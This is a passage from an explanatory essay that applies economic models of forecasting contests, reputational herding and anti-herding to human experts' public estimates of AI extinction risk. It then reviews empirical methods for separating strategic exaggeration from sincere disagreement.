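Forecasters exaggerate when θ is below that value and herd when it is above. They are honest only at that value, where the two incentives cancel out. If θ rises to τ(τ+ν)/2ν, the weight on private evidence falls to zero. At or above this level, forecasts can no longer reveal the exact signal, and only vague messages such as "above" or "below" can carry information.

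In the example, the two experts switch from exaggerating to herding at θ = 0.25, and the breakdown occurs at θ = 1. The table shows their public forecasts under each set of incentives.

| Incentive | Weight on private evidence | Doubter says | Pessimist says |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: private evidence alone | 1 | 0.1% | 70% |
| Contest only (θ = 0) | 0.618 | 0.6% | 42% |
| Both, exactly balanced (θ = 0.25), or honest | 0.5 | 1.0% | 34% |
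| Both, with more concern for reputation (θ = 0.5) | 0.366 | 1.9% | 25% |
| Reputation only, before a trusting audience | 0.25 | 3.3% | 19% |
| None: consensus alone | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The values of θ depend on the units in which the model measures errors, so they don't show how vain a real expert would have to be. The more useful result is that the same person, with the same evidence, might exaggerate for a public that remembers only who was right, but herd for a board or grant committee that rewards caution because it trusts its experts and checks their work afterwards.

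Work by Marinovic and colleagues suggests that the pull toward exaggeration is stronger in practice. They estimated that US growth forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 an honest forecast would give it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that people in a real tournament misreport when they benefit from it, though there the temptation came from impatience for the reward.

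### Can a listener undo the exaggeration?

In the contest model, a forecaster's public estimate always lies between her honest forecast and her raw signal. A sceptic may exaggerate her doubt, but she never poses as a pessimist. Shading doesn't move her estimate across the consensus either. If these were the only pressures on a famous sceptic, listeners could be sure that he thinks the risk is lower than the consensus, and would be unsure only about how much lower.

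The basic contest model leaves out commercial and political motives, because it assumes that forecasters don't care what people do after hearing them. Marinovic and colleagues add such a motive by rewarding optimism (or pessimism) directly, which moves every forecast in the same direction whatever the evidence. If the consensus were 10%, an executive who privately thought the risk slightly higher could end up saying 5%, which a contest alone would never make him do.

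A listener who knows the incentives can also work out how much a forecaster is exaggerating. Suppose the doubter says 0.6%, and she knows that the doubter is in a contest and that τ and ν are equal. She moves 81% (0.5 divided by 0.618) of the distance from 10% to 0.6% in log-odds, which gives the doubter's honest estimate of 1.0%. If every listener made this correction, exaggeration would mislead nobody, but forecasters would still have to exaggerate to stay competitive.

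But the correction depends on knowing what the speaker is rewarded for. The 0.6% she hears could come from an honest expert with stronger evidence, and then it needs no correction. It could also come from someone speaking to a trusting audience who moved an honest forecast of about 0.03% towards the consensus. Across all the cases, the honest forecast behind the 0.6% varies by a factor of about thirty.

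She also needs to know how precise the speaker's private evidence is. The next table varies that precision relative to the public information and keeps the doubter's signal at 0.1%. The last column shows how much of the doubter's distance from the consensus, in log-odds, comes from exaggeration.

| τ/ν | Honest weight | Contest weight | Honest forecast | Contest forecast | Exaggerated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
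| 10 | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.15% | 0.15% | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.270 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 9.6% | 6.6% | 90% |

An expert with excellent evidence hardly exaggerates. Her honest forecast is already far from the crowd, and rivals with equally good evidence give little weight to the prior, so she gains almost nothing by moving further. Experts with poor evidence exaggerate much more relative to their honest disagreement. The contest weight is 1.24 times the honest one when τ/ν is 1, and about 9.6 times when τ/ν is 0.01. An expert with evidence that weak would barely differ from everyone else if she forecast honestly, so nearly all of her apparent disagreement is strategic.

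The motive to exaggerate depends on the quality of forecasters' private evidence relative to public information. Both are poor for AI extinction, an event that has never happened, so the lack of strong evidence doesn't show that forecasts of it are mostly exaggeration. Without a firm shared starting point, forecasts don't cluster tightly, and contestants have less reason to exaggerate to stand out. In the limit where ν is zero, the contest weight and the honest weight are both 1.

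Exaggeration can even help a listener who averages many forecasts. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* analyses a contest of this kind and finds that the average of the exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Every honest forecaster gives weight to the same prior, so an honest average counts the prior too heavily. If the truth in the example were 1%, a large crowd of honest experts would average about 3.2% (in log-odds), and a large crowd of contestants about 2.5%. A policymaker who averaged all the published estimates might therefore benefit from the competition, but one who listened only to the most famous expert would be worse off.

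### Disagreement without any private evidence

Even the weakest forecaster in the table has some evidence of her own. Laster and colleagues modeled forecasters who have no private evidence. These forecasters confer with one another and hold identical expectations, yet they still publish a range of predictions.

Suppose 100 economists agree that there is a 20% chance of 2% growth next year and a 5% chance of 4% growth, with the remaining probability spread over other values. They care only about publicity, which those who predict correctly share equally. If they all predicted 2%, each would have a 20% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. Anyone who switched to 4% would have a 5% chance of getting all of it, an expected share 25 times as large. Others would switch too until the advantage disappeared, with about 20 economists at 2%, five at 4%, and the same expected share for each.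 In general, the number of forecasters who predict a value is proportional to the probability they all assign to it, n(x) = N·f(x), so their predictions spread out in the same shape as their shared belief.

When employers also pay for accuracy, forecasters keep their predictions closer to the middle. If some employers care more about publicity than others do, the forecasters who work for them make the outlying predictions, because they lose least by being wrong. Laster and colleagues also note that real differences of opinion reduce the need for forecasters to spread out in this way, since those who already disagree are less likely to make similar predictions.

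Readers can't correct for this kind of exaggeration, because the economist who predicts 4% growth and the one who predicts zero believe the same thing and could have swapped forecasts. Readers could at least tell from the doubter's 0.6% which way her evidence pointed, whereas here they can tell from an outlying forecast only that somebody had an incentive to make it.

The two models' predictions converge as private evidence becomes worthless. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that as τ approaches zero, contestants' forecasts spread out as widely as the prior itself. Each contestant still thinks she is following her own signal, but the signal is almost pure noise, so someone who saw only the range of forecasts could not tell these contestants from forecasters who had scattered on purpose.

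Both models concern quantities that can take many values, like a growth rate. A p(doom) is a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't, and this changes the best strategy. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds that someone who wants to beat a rival at this kind of forecast should typically exaggerate towards zero or one, which isn't always away from the consensus. The pessimist, whose honest forecast is 34%, would presumably go down towards her colleagues' 10%, and an outsider would think she was herding. Contestants exaggerate away from the consensus in the log-odds example only because it assumes that someone will one day announce the correct log-odds.

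*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more extreme result for large contests in which everyone holds the same belief. With enough contestants, everyone forecasts either 0% or 100%, and as their number grows, the share forecasting 100% approaches the probability they all believe. If everyone in a large contest privately put the risk of extinction at 10%, about nine in ten would publicly call extinction impossible and one in ten would call it certain, so they would appear to disagree sharply despite holding the same belief.

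Researchers' survey answers, with a median of 5%, look nothing like this. But nobody wins anything for an anonymous survey answer, so the survey is a poor test of how people would answer in a contest. Public estimates might be a better one. Huang's 0% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% are about where the model would put them, but Hinton, Amodei and Musk give ranges between 10% and 25%, where the model predicts there should be nobody. It would also be hard for a contest to reward a correct forecast of 100%, because nobody would be alive to receive the prize.

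Laster and colleagues briefly discuss another reward that avoids this problem. Their Rolodex hypothesis, named after the card index in which reporters kept their contacts, is that a forecaster gets publicity for holding an extreme view whether or not it proves correct. People who want to hear the case for a boom or a crash look up the economist who always predicts one. Her forecasts should therefore be consistently high or consistently low, since a reporter needs to know in advance what she will say. Unlike a contest prize, this publicity can come before anyone knows the outcome.

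## Can dissent make an expert look talented when nobody will see the outcome?

A forecasting contest needs a result to score. Extinction would leave nobody to win it, and survival would be very weak evidence about who was right.

Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 0.01%, and a listener trusts them equally. If humanity survives the century, the listener should favour the optimist by about 10 to 9, or 53% to 47%, because the experts had put the chance of survival at 90% and 99.99%. Musk, who gave 20% within ten years, would lose only slightly more credibility, because survival to 2035 would favour the optimist by 5 to 4. Experts run a serious risk only if they forecast near-certain extinction. Survival past the stated date would count about ten thousand to one against someone who had put the chance of extinction at 99.99%.

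The missing outcome also gives sceptics a small advantage, because a forecast of 0% will look right to anyone alive to judge it. Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors are a little easier to test, if they give a date and define the catastrophe clearly.

When nobody will see the outcome, experts no longer have a contest to win by exaggerating, and they also lose the reason Ottaviani and Sørensen gave for shading towards the consensus. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, notes that economists who model reputation usually assume the market eventually learns whether a decision was correct. But Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, list several models in which the audience never finds out and has to judge experts by what they say.

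### Overstating early and refusing to change later

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who decides over time how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative to change his investment when new information arrives.

An invented example shows how one motive can produce both habits. Suppose, as in the contest example, that a field has a consensus of 10% and public information of precision 1. A sharp expert has private evidence of precision 4, so she gives it a weight of 0.8 when she forecasts honestly. A dull expert has private evidence of precision 0.25 and should give it a weight of only 0.2. Honest forecasts by sharp experts therefore scatter about twice as widely around the consensus, with a standard deviation of 0.89 in log-odds compared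 with 0.45 for dull experts.

An audience that knows this can judge an expert without learning the truth. The table assumes that the audience initially thinks she is equally likely to be sharp or dull and takes her forecast to be honest.

| Her forecast | Distance from consensus (log-odds) | Odds that she is sharp |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 5.7% or 17% | 0.61 | even |
| 3.9% or 23% | 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
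| 1.5% or 45% | 2 | about 900 to 1 |

A dull expert who believes 8% can greatly improve her reputation by saying 4%. Sharp experts then have to give more extreme estimates to avoid being mistaken for her. Listeners may come to expect this exaggeration and discount what they hear, but anyone who gives an honest estimate will then look dull.

Suppose each expert then receives another piece of evidence as good as her last. The sharp expert already knew most of what she needed, so her honest revisions have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for the dull expert. A large revision is therefore a sign of dullness, even though a large initial departure from the consensus was a sign of sharpness. This gives an expert who wants to look sharp a reason to start far from the consensus and then stick to her estimate.

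Prendergast and Stole emphasise that their result comes purely from the audience learning about the manager's competence, so they don't need to assume that the manager's pay encourages or discourages gambling. Applied to p(doom), their model predicts that an expert will give a striking early estimate and later defend it against new evidence. The early estimate would still indicate whether her evidence pointed to higher or lower risk, because she would be exaggerating real evidence.

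### Experts who know how good they are

*Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) found that managers with no private knowledge of their ability herd, while managers with enough of it contradict others more often than is efficient.

A small example reproduces both results. Anna and Beth sit on a panel, and the host asks each in turn whether AI could plausibly wipe out humanity. Yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. Half of all experts are smart and know the right answer, while the other half are dull and have evidence no better than a coin toss. Anna speaks first and answers honestly, so she is right 75% of the time. The audience never learns the right answer and sees only whether Beth agrees with Anna.

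Suppose first that Beth doesn't know whether she is smart. Two smart experts always agree, and any other honest pair agrees half the time. Listeners who think Beth is honest will put the chance that she is smart at 60% if she agrees with Anna and 33% if she disagrees, so she agrees whatever her evidence.

The result changes if Beth knows her ability. A smart Beth can follow her evidence, which contradicts Anna a quarter of the time. A dull Beth has nothing to add and should defer to Anna. But if dull experts always deferred, disagreeing would prove that Beth was smart, so a dull Beth would be tempted to disagree. She loses that temptation only when she too disagrees a quarter of the time, because agreeing and disagreeing then give her the same reputation. In this case, half the dissent audiences hear comes from experts who know nothing about the question.

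A dull Beth disagrees less often when the audience is more likely to learn the answer before it judges her. If that chance is 50%, she disagrees only about 14% of the time, and if it is above 82%, she never disagrees.

But self-knowledge doesn't always produce dissent. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, found that stock analysts keep their earnings forecasts closer to prior expectations, and to forecasts other analysts have already announced, than their information justifies. Weaker analysts do this to pass for stronger ones. One likely reason this differs from Avery and Chevalier's result is that companies soon report their earnings, which makes bluffing risky.

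Shared evidence also encourages conformity. Dassiou (1999), in *The impact of signal dependence and own ability awareness on herding behaviour*, considers managers who know their own ability and receive informative, perfectly correlated signals, and treats self-knowledge as reducing herding and correlation as increasing it. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reaches a similar conclusion about correlated information, and adds that people with a high reputation are less likely to follow the herd because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome harms them less. AI researchers read many of the same papers and argue about the same systems, so their evidence is probably quite correlated. On this reasoning, most of them should give similar estimates, and any dissenters should come disproportionately from the most admired.

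Avery and Chevalier's model is compatible with Prendergast and Stole's, because the two concern different kinds of behavior. Managers presumably learn about their own ability as they get older, so Avery and Chevalier's model predicts that late in their careers they will be bolder about contradicting other people's opinions. Prendergast and Stole's predicts that they will be more conservative about changing their own. An eminent expert could therefore contradict colleagues readily and still never revise his own estimate.

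### Contradicting advice to show that one doesn't need it

*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) models decision makers who can use other people's recommendations as well as their own information. Those who care about their reputation contradict the recommendations too often. Able people need advice less, so overruling it is a way to look able. Some decision makers don't consult anyone, even when the advice is free. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), stresses that these results don't require a tournament or any competition for a job.

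Levy's 2005 model of judges can be used to estimate the size of the effect. A judge has to accept or reject a plaintiff's argument. Past rulings favour accepting it and are right with probability q. The judge's own reading of the law is right with probability t. She knows t, but the people who might promote her know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

A judge who wants the correct decision should follow her own reading over conflicting past rulings only when t, the probability that her reading is right, is greater than q, the probability that the past rulings are right. If q is 0.8, only two-fifths of judges are good enough to do so. If a judge instead cares only about looking able, and her evaluators always learn the right answer, the cut-off for t falls to about 0.56 on Levy's assumptions. Nearly nine in ten judges would then overrule past rulings that conflicted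 with their own reading.

Hiding the right answer from the evaluators leaves an equilibrium with almost the same cut-off, about 0.56, but it is much more fragile. Conforming and dissenting must now earn judges the same reputation, because otherwise every judge would choose whichever earned more. A judge therefore gains no reputation by following her evidence, and will follow it only if she at least slightly prefers to be right. Experts on AI extinction presumably have that preference, but in the model their audience has no way to enforce it.

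Appeals partly solve this problem for courts. A judge who contradicts earlier rulings is more likely to provoke an appeal, and a reversal exposes her mistake, so the weakest judges avoid doing so. Levy finds that judges decide more efficiently when a promotion committee can learn the right answer only through appeals than when it can learn it independently, because relying on appeals puts the risk of exposure mainly on dissenters. Critics can attack the argument behind an extreme p(doom), but no higher court can rule that the estimate was wrong.

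A decision maker's concern for her reputation can also make her advisers less honest. In Levy's 2004 model, even advisers who care only about a good outcome distort their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to overreact against them. *Reputation and Information Aggregation* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2019) finds that a moderate concern for reputation is best. A decision maker who cares too much about her reputation stops asking for advice, but one who cares too little is tempted to ask for it regardless of what she already knows, which can weaken her advisers' incentive to tell the truth.

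On Levy's account, a famous scientist who ignores the literature on AI risk might be showing that he can do without it. He would behave the same way if he had looked at it and thought it was poor.

### When being the only smart expert is worth more

So far Beth has cared only about looking smart herself. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume instead that an expert is most valuable when she is the only smart one. If being the only smart one is valuable enough, the second expert to speak always opposes the first, but otherwise she may herd.

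The panel example can show how valuable it must be to look smart when Anna is not before Beth has a reason to dissent. Suppose again that Beth doesn't know her own ability and that the audience never learns the answer. Looking smart is worth 1 to her if Anna is smart too, and V if Anna is not. Looking dull is worth nothing. The table shows what an audience concludes if it thinks both women are honest.

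| Beth's answer | Both smart | Only Anna smart | Only Beth smart | Neither smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Anna | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disagrees with Anna | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Agreement is worth 0.4 + 0.2V to Beth, and disagreement is worth V/3. Disagreement pays more when V is greater than 3, so being the only smart expert must be worth more than three times as much as being one of two. If θ is the share of experts who are smart, the condition becomes

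V > 1 + 1/θ

V needs to exceed only about 2.1 when nine in ten experts are smart, but 11 when one in ten is. Opposition is therefore most tempting in a field already known for brilliant people, because agreeing there mostly suggests that Beth is one of many clever people.

With V at 4, agreeing is worth 1.2 to Beth and disagreeing is worth 1.33. Her evidence doesn't affect either figure, so she contradicts Anna even when she thinks Anna is right. Suppose the audience realises that Beth always does this. It then learns nothing from her dissent and keeps its initial opinion of both women, which is worth 1.25 to Beth. If she unexpectedly agreed and the audience took that to mean her evidence matched Anna's, she would get only 1.2, so she keeps dissenting even though the audience knows why.

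This opposition depends on the answer staying hidden. In the example, smart experts never make mistakes, so an audience that learns the answer will know that anyone who got it wrong is dull. If V is 4 and the audience is trusting, a chance of exposure above one in eight is enough to stop Beth from contradicting Anna when their evidence matches.

A listener should learn nothing from the direction of Beth's dissent, because she would have warned of the danger if Anna had dismissed it. Under Effinger and Polborn's mechanism, an expert would therefore change sides if the prominent colleague she opposed changed sides first, whereas an expert of Prendergast and Stole's type would keep her position.

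### Contradicting one's own evidence to keep a lead

An expert with an established reputation may have more to gain from damaging a rival than from being right. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts who answer a yes-or-no question at the same time, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Each expert is either wise, with perfect information, or ordinary, with evidence that is right with probability γ, between a half and 1. Each knows which type she is, but the audience doesn't. It thinks one of them, the stronger expert, is more likely to be wise.

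After the experts have answered, the audience learns the truth with probability μ. Wise experts care only about their own reputation. Ordinary experts care about how theirs compares with the rival's, and in the main version of the model their payoff is

own reputation ÷ (own reputation + rival's reputation)

where reputation means the audience's final probability that an expert is wise. The payoff can represent a share of a busy listener's attention.

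Suppose that the audience initially gives the stronger expert a 90% chance of being wise and the weaker one a 50% chance, and that ordinary experts' evidence is right 60% of the time. If the audience thinks both experts are honest and doesn't learn the truth, its opinions change as follows.

| Their answers | Stronger expert's reputation | Weaker expert's reputation | Stronger expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
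| Agree | 93% | 62% | 60% |
| Disagree | 80% | 9% | 90% |

A disagreement hurts both experts' reputations, but the audience mostly blames the weaker one. The stronger expert ends up with a much larger share.

The expert can't see her rival's answer in advance, so she has to guess it from her own evidence. If she is ordinary, there is a 56% chance that her rival's answer will match that evidence. Stating the opposite of what her evidence indicates therefore raises the chance that they disagree from 44% to 56%. But if the audience learns the truth and she was wrong, they will know that she isn't wise.

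With these numbers, an ordinary stronger expert always contradicts her evidence if μ is below about 18% and always reports it honestly if μ is above about 21%. In between, she does each some of the time. A moderate chance of exposure is enough to keep her honest. The weaker expert always reports what she believes, because contradicting someone who is probably wise would hurt her reputation too much. Wise experts are honest too, although Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show that even they may lie if they care enough about how they compare with the other expert and the truth is very unlikely to come out.

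If the stronger expert always contradicts her evidence, the two experts disagree far more often than they would if both were honest. Two ordinary experts whose evidence is right 85% of the time would honestly disagree in about 26% of cases. If the stronger one reverses her answer, they disagree in about 74%. Better evidence can increase her temptation to dissent, because it also helps her predict what her rival will say.

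A contestant who dissents still favors the side her evidence supports, but when nobody will see the outcome, the stronger expert may argue for the side she thinks is wrong. This goes beyond anti-herding, in which an expert overstates an honest forecast.

The result depends on a gap in reputation as well as a hidden truth. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that both experts are honest when they start with equal reputations. They can also be honest when the expert with the better reputation takes the whole prize, because the stronger expert then gains nothing from widening her lead. Applied to AI, the model implies that a laureate has little reason to deceive when he argues with another laureate, but more when he argues with a little-known researcher. The model also assumes a question with two equally likely answers. Most AI researchers don't think extinction is as likely as not, and they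 can disagree by degrees when they give a p(doom).

There is little direct evidence that real experts behave like this. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez give the example of the Count of Floridablanca, chief minister of Charles III of Spain. In the 1780s he repeatedly rejected warnings from the Count of Aranda, his subordinate in Paris, that Spain's American colonies might follow the United States to independence. Aranda was right, but nothing in the story shows that Floridablanca privately agreed with him. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez concede that it is hard to attribute any particular case of dissent to this motive.

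Economists don't all expect a distant outcome to encourage dissent. *How will they fare on “Judgment Day”?* (Oprea, 2016), a student thesis, models professionals whose reputation depends both on how their decisions compare with their colleagues' and on how those decisions turn out. It predicts more herding when the outcome lies far in the future. When an audience can't check the answer, dissenters therefore gain if it believes that able people think for themselves, while conformists gain if it believes that able people usually reach the same conclusion, as Beth's audience believed at first.

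### What the models predict for a scientist and a company owner

These models fit a celebrated scientist better than a company owner. The scientist's standing depends on what people think of his judgement, and he is famous enough to survive a mistake. Investors and customers can judge an owner by his products and profits, so he has less need to prove himself through a p(doom). The table's predictions for the owner assume that he also wants people to respect his judgement about AI, and that they rate his scientific knowledge below that of leading researchers.

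| Model | What the audience goes by | Must it see the outcome? | Who dissents | Celebrated scientist | Company owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting contest | Who came closest | Yes | Everyone, to some degree | No clear prediction for extinction | No clear prediction for extinction |
| Prendergast and Stole | Size of the first estimate and of later changes | No | Everyone at first | States a bold figure early and resists revising it | Does the same if he wants to look like a fast learner |
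| Trueman | Apparent skill as a forecaster | Earnings do come out in his setting | Nobody; weaker experts copy | Has less need to copy | Stays close to figures that leading experts have announced |
| Avery and Chevalier | Whether the expert follows others | No | Experts who know their own ability | Contradicts colleagues too often | Herds if unsure of his judgement about AI; otherwise dissents |
| Levy | Whether the expert overrules advice | Yes, as modelled; dissent can survive without it | Able people, and less able people imitating them | Rejects the prevailing view and may not consult those who hold it | Overrules his own technical advisers |
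| Effinger and Polborn | Whether the expert seems to be the only smart one | Not in the panel example | The later speaker, if being the only smart expert is valuable enough | Opposes a prominent colleague, and changes sides if the colleague does | Opposes the leading scientists only if he gains from replacing them as the expert |
| Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez | The experts' relative reputations | No; dissent is likeliest when it probably won't | The stronger expert, if ordinary | May argue against his own evidence when facing a lesser-known rival, but is honest with equals | Says what he believes when facing a leading scientist |

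## How can exaggeration be told apart from sincere disagreement?

An exaggerated forecast looks just like an honest one at first. Economists can sometimes tell them apart once they know the outcome. Their methods don't work for extinction forecasts, but their results show how common exaggeration is and how easily honest forecasters can appear to exaggerate.

### Forecasts that overshoot

A forecaster's error is her forecast minus the outcome. If her high forecasts usually proved too high and her low ones too low, she could improve her record by moving them all towards the middle. An honest forecaster would already have done so, so her errors should be uncorrelated with her forecasts. An exaggerator makes her forecasts too extreme, so her errors should be positively correlated with them.

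In the growth-rate model from the contest section, the size of the overshoot depends on two weights, the weight H that an honest forecaster would give her private evidence and the weight α that she actually gives it:

average distance of the outcome from the prior = (H/α) × distance of the forecast from the prior

For honest forecasters, the ratio is 1. For contestants whose private evidence is as precise as the public information, it is 0.5/0.618, or 0.81, so when they forecast growth one point above the prior, growth is on average 0.81 points above it. For an expert who moves her forecast toward the prior to impress a trusting audience, the ratio is 2, so the outcome is on average twice as far from the prior as her forecast.

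Marinovic and colleagues studied 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The correlation between forecasts and errors was 0.41, and the weights they estimated give a ratio of about a half. But all the forecasters in a given year were trying to predict the same growth figure, so the sample contains only 33 outcomes. Their significance tests treat the observations as independent, which Marinovic and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

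Researchers can check stock analysts' forecasts against far more outcomes, because companies report earnings every few months. Analysts in I/B/E/S, a database of earnings forecasts, exaggerate their differences with the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose information justified a forecast 10 cents above the consensus would typically publish one 24 cents above it.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that only requires counting how often forecasts prove too high or too low. If an analyst honestly reports the middle of her range of expectations, the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below her forecast, whichever side of the consensus she is on. The test averages two shares: the above-consensus forecasts that proved too high and the below-consensus forecasts that proved too low. Honest forecasts score 0.5, exaggerated ones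 score higher, and herded ones score lower. General optimism doesn't distort the result much, because it raises one share and lowers the other. They also designed the test to stay reliable when analysts share information or a surprise affects the whole industry. They found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt ran the same test on forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data up to December 2024. About 77% of forecasters scored above 0.5, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

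### Honest people overshoot too

Overshooting shows that a forecast was too extreme, but not that the forecaster knew it. The plumber who forgot the builder's record and sincerely said 75% would fail every test described so far. Marinovic and colleagues say that their results are consistent with overconfidence and may overstate exaggeration if forecasters start from different beliefs. Allayioti and Garratt similarly distinguish an honest forecaster with a bad model from one who distorts her forecast on purpose. They attribute most of the disagreement in their data to differing views and noise.

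Noise can even make the same person look like both an exaggerator and a herder. Suppose a forecaster predicts 3% growth because of a spreadsheet error, while her colleagues expect 2%. A month later she corrects the error and predicts 2%, which turns out to be right. A test based on errors counts her first forecast as exaggeration because it overshot, and a test based on revisions counts her move towards the consensus as herding. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that common tests falsely indicate herding when forecasters differ because of noise or out-of-date information. He found no support for herding in US forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013.

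Allayioti and Garratt's results show the same conflict. When they tested whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus, nearly nine in ten appeared to herd, although most of them had also overshot. The share that appeared to herd fell below half when they assumed forecasters could see only an older consensus.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found a better way to tell strategic forecasts from mistaken ones. A forecaster who just overreacts to news should overreact to all of it, whereas one who wants to stand out should give too much weight to what only she knows and too little to what everyone knows. Gemmi and Valchev found the second pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Forecasters gave too little weight to the previous survey's average forecast, which the study used as the public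 news, and too much to the rest of their information.

Gemmi and Valchev then ran the test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which staff prepare for policymakers and the Fed publishes only five years later. They found no bias of either kind. This is the strongest evidence that some exaggeration is deliberate, but it isn't conclusive. A forecaster who sincerely thinks her rivals' forecasts are worthless would also ignore their average, and Fed staff may be better forecasters for reasons unrelated to publicity. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the true spread of beliefs is 20 to 80% smaller than the spread of survey answers.

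### Who departs furthest from the consensus?

If forecasters exaggerate for publicity, those who most need publicity should differ most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who depend on attracting clients, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for economists at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers.

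The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Independents were therefore not consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than the rest. Their bold forecasts were also no more accurate than the consensus, which beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. Publicity explains these results well. But economists with unusual views may also be more likely to leave a corporation to work independently, so the independents' forecasts could be sincere.

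Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, also found that forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established. In the *Business Week* survey, they moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus with every ten years of experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Lamont attributes this to reputation, and the pattern fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction that experts grow bolder with age. It would also fit veterans who sincerely trust outdated methods. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on the Philadelphia survey and got contradictory results, which its author links to a difference in method between the surveys.

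In most of these studies, researchers have to guess what forecasters knew about each other's views. An Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts avoids this problem by controlling what participants are told about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* (2021) used this survey and found that firms significantly anti-herd, meaning they move their forecasts away from the consensus, though less so when inflation is low. The study suggests that firms over-respond to the consensus when they are paying more attention to inflation. A firm answering a survey gains less from looking brilliant than an economist who sells a newsletter, so this result is a reason not to treat every departure from the consensus as a bid for reputation.

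### Evidence of herding

Other studies find that forecasters move closer together. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts covering a company. Adding analysts should make forecasts less spread out if analysts want to agree with one another, and more spread out if they want to differ. The study found strong evidence that they want to agree. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding among analysts who had just changed employer.

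Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, estimated that when a colleague published a forecast one cent above an analyst's own, the analyst raised hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They found no support for the idea that career concerns made analysts either herd or anti-herd. Analysts may just be learning from each other, as an honest forecaster should.

People can still rely too much on what they learn from others. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly varied what people could see before they forecast company earnings. People who saw others' estimates gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less accurate because it contained less independent information.

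Herding also doesn't prove that anyone is protecting a reputation. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf, in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, studied 453 German professionals whose individual forecasts were never published, so outsiders couldn't judge them. When the previous average forecast for US shares rose by two standard deviations, a forecaster became about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise, compared with a usual rate of 39%. Rangvid and colleagues think the forecasters considered what other investors believed because those beliefs move share prices.

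These findings don't necessarily contradict the evidence of overshooting, because an analyst can move a third of the way towards a colleague's forecast and still exaggerate the difference that remains. But the findings mean we can't assume that any prominent forecaster who disagrees with the others is probably exaggerating.

### Does anonymity make forecasters honest?

Comparing people's named forecasts with their anonymous ones seems an obvious way to detect exaggeration. If forecasters exaggerate in public, their anonymous forecasts should be closer together than their named ones. The Philadelphia survey withholds names partly so that economists feel free to report what they believe.

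Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in *Business Week*. Anonymity may free forecasters from pressure to conform. Alternatively, they may send the survey the numbers they have already prepared for clients and the press. People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that this often happens, and Gemmi and Valchev present evidence of it. An anonymous answer is therefore informative only if the respondent wrote a new one rather than reusing a public one. A researcher known for a p(doom) of 20% will probably write 20% on a confidential form too, whether or not he believes it.

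### Why these tests don't work for extinction

Tests based on forecast errors need informative outcomes, and neither extinction nor survival would provide one. Even a clear outcome would be a single observation, whereas Marinovic and colleagues had 33 years of growth figures and still worried about their sample.

Some of the other tests don't need an outcome, but they need data that nobody has. A revision test needs many dated estimates from the same person, all for the same event and deadline. Few people have published more than two or three figures for AI extinction, and the event they are estimating often changes from one figure to the next. Gemmi and Valchev's method also needs a measure of the news that everyone received, and experts on AI risk disagree about what counts as news.

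Comparing risk estimates by employer, as Laster and colleagues did, would be easy but misleading. People who fear AI go to work on AI safety, while those who don't are happier building products, so the two groups' estimates would differ even if everyone were honest.

### Six substitute tests

A listener who can't check the forecast can still examine the person making it. None of the following tests is strong, and each can mislead in a different way.

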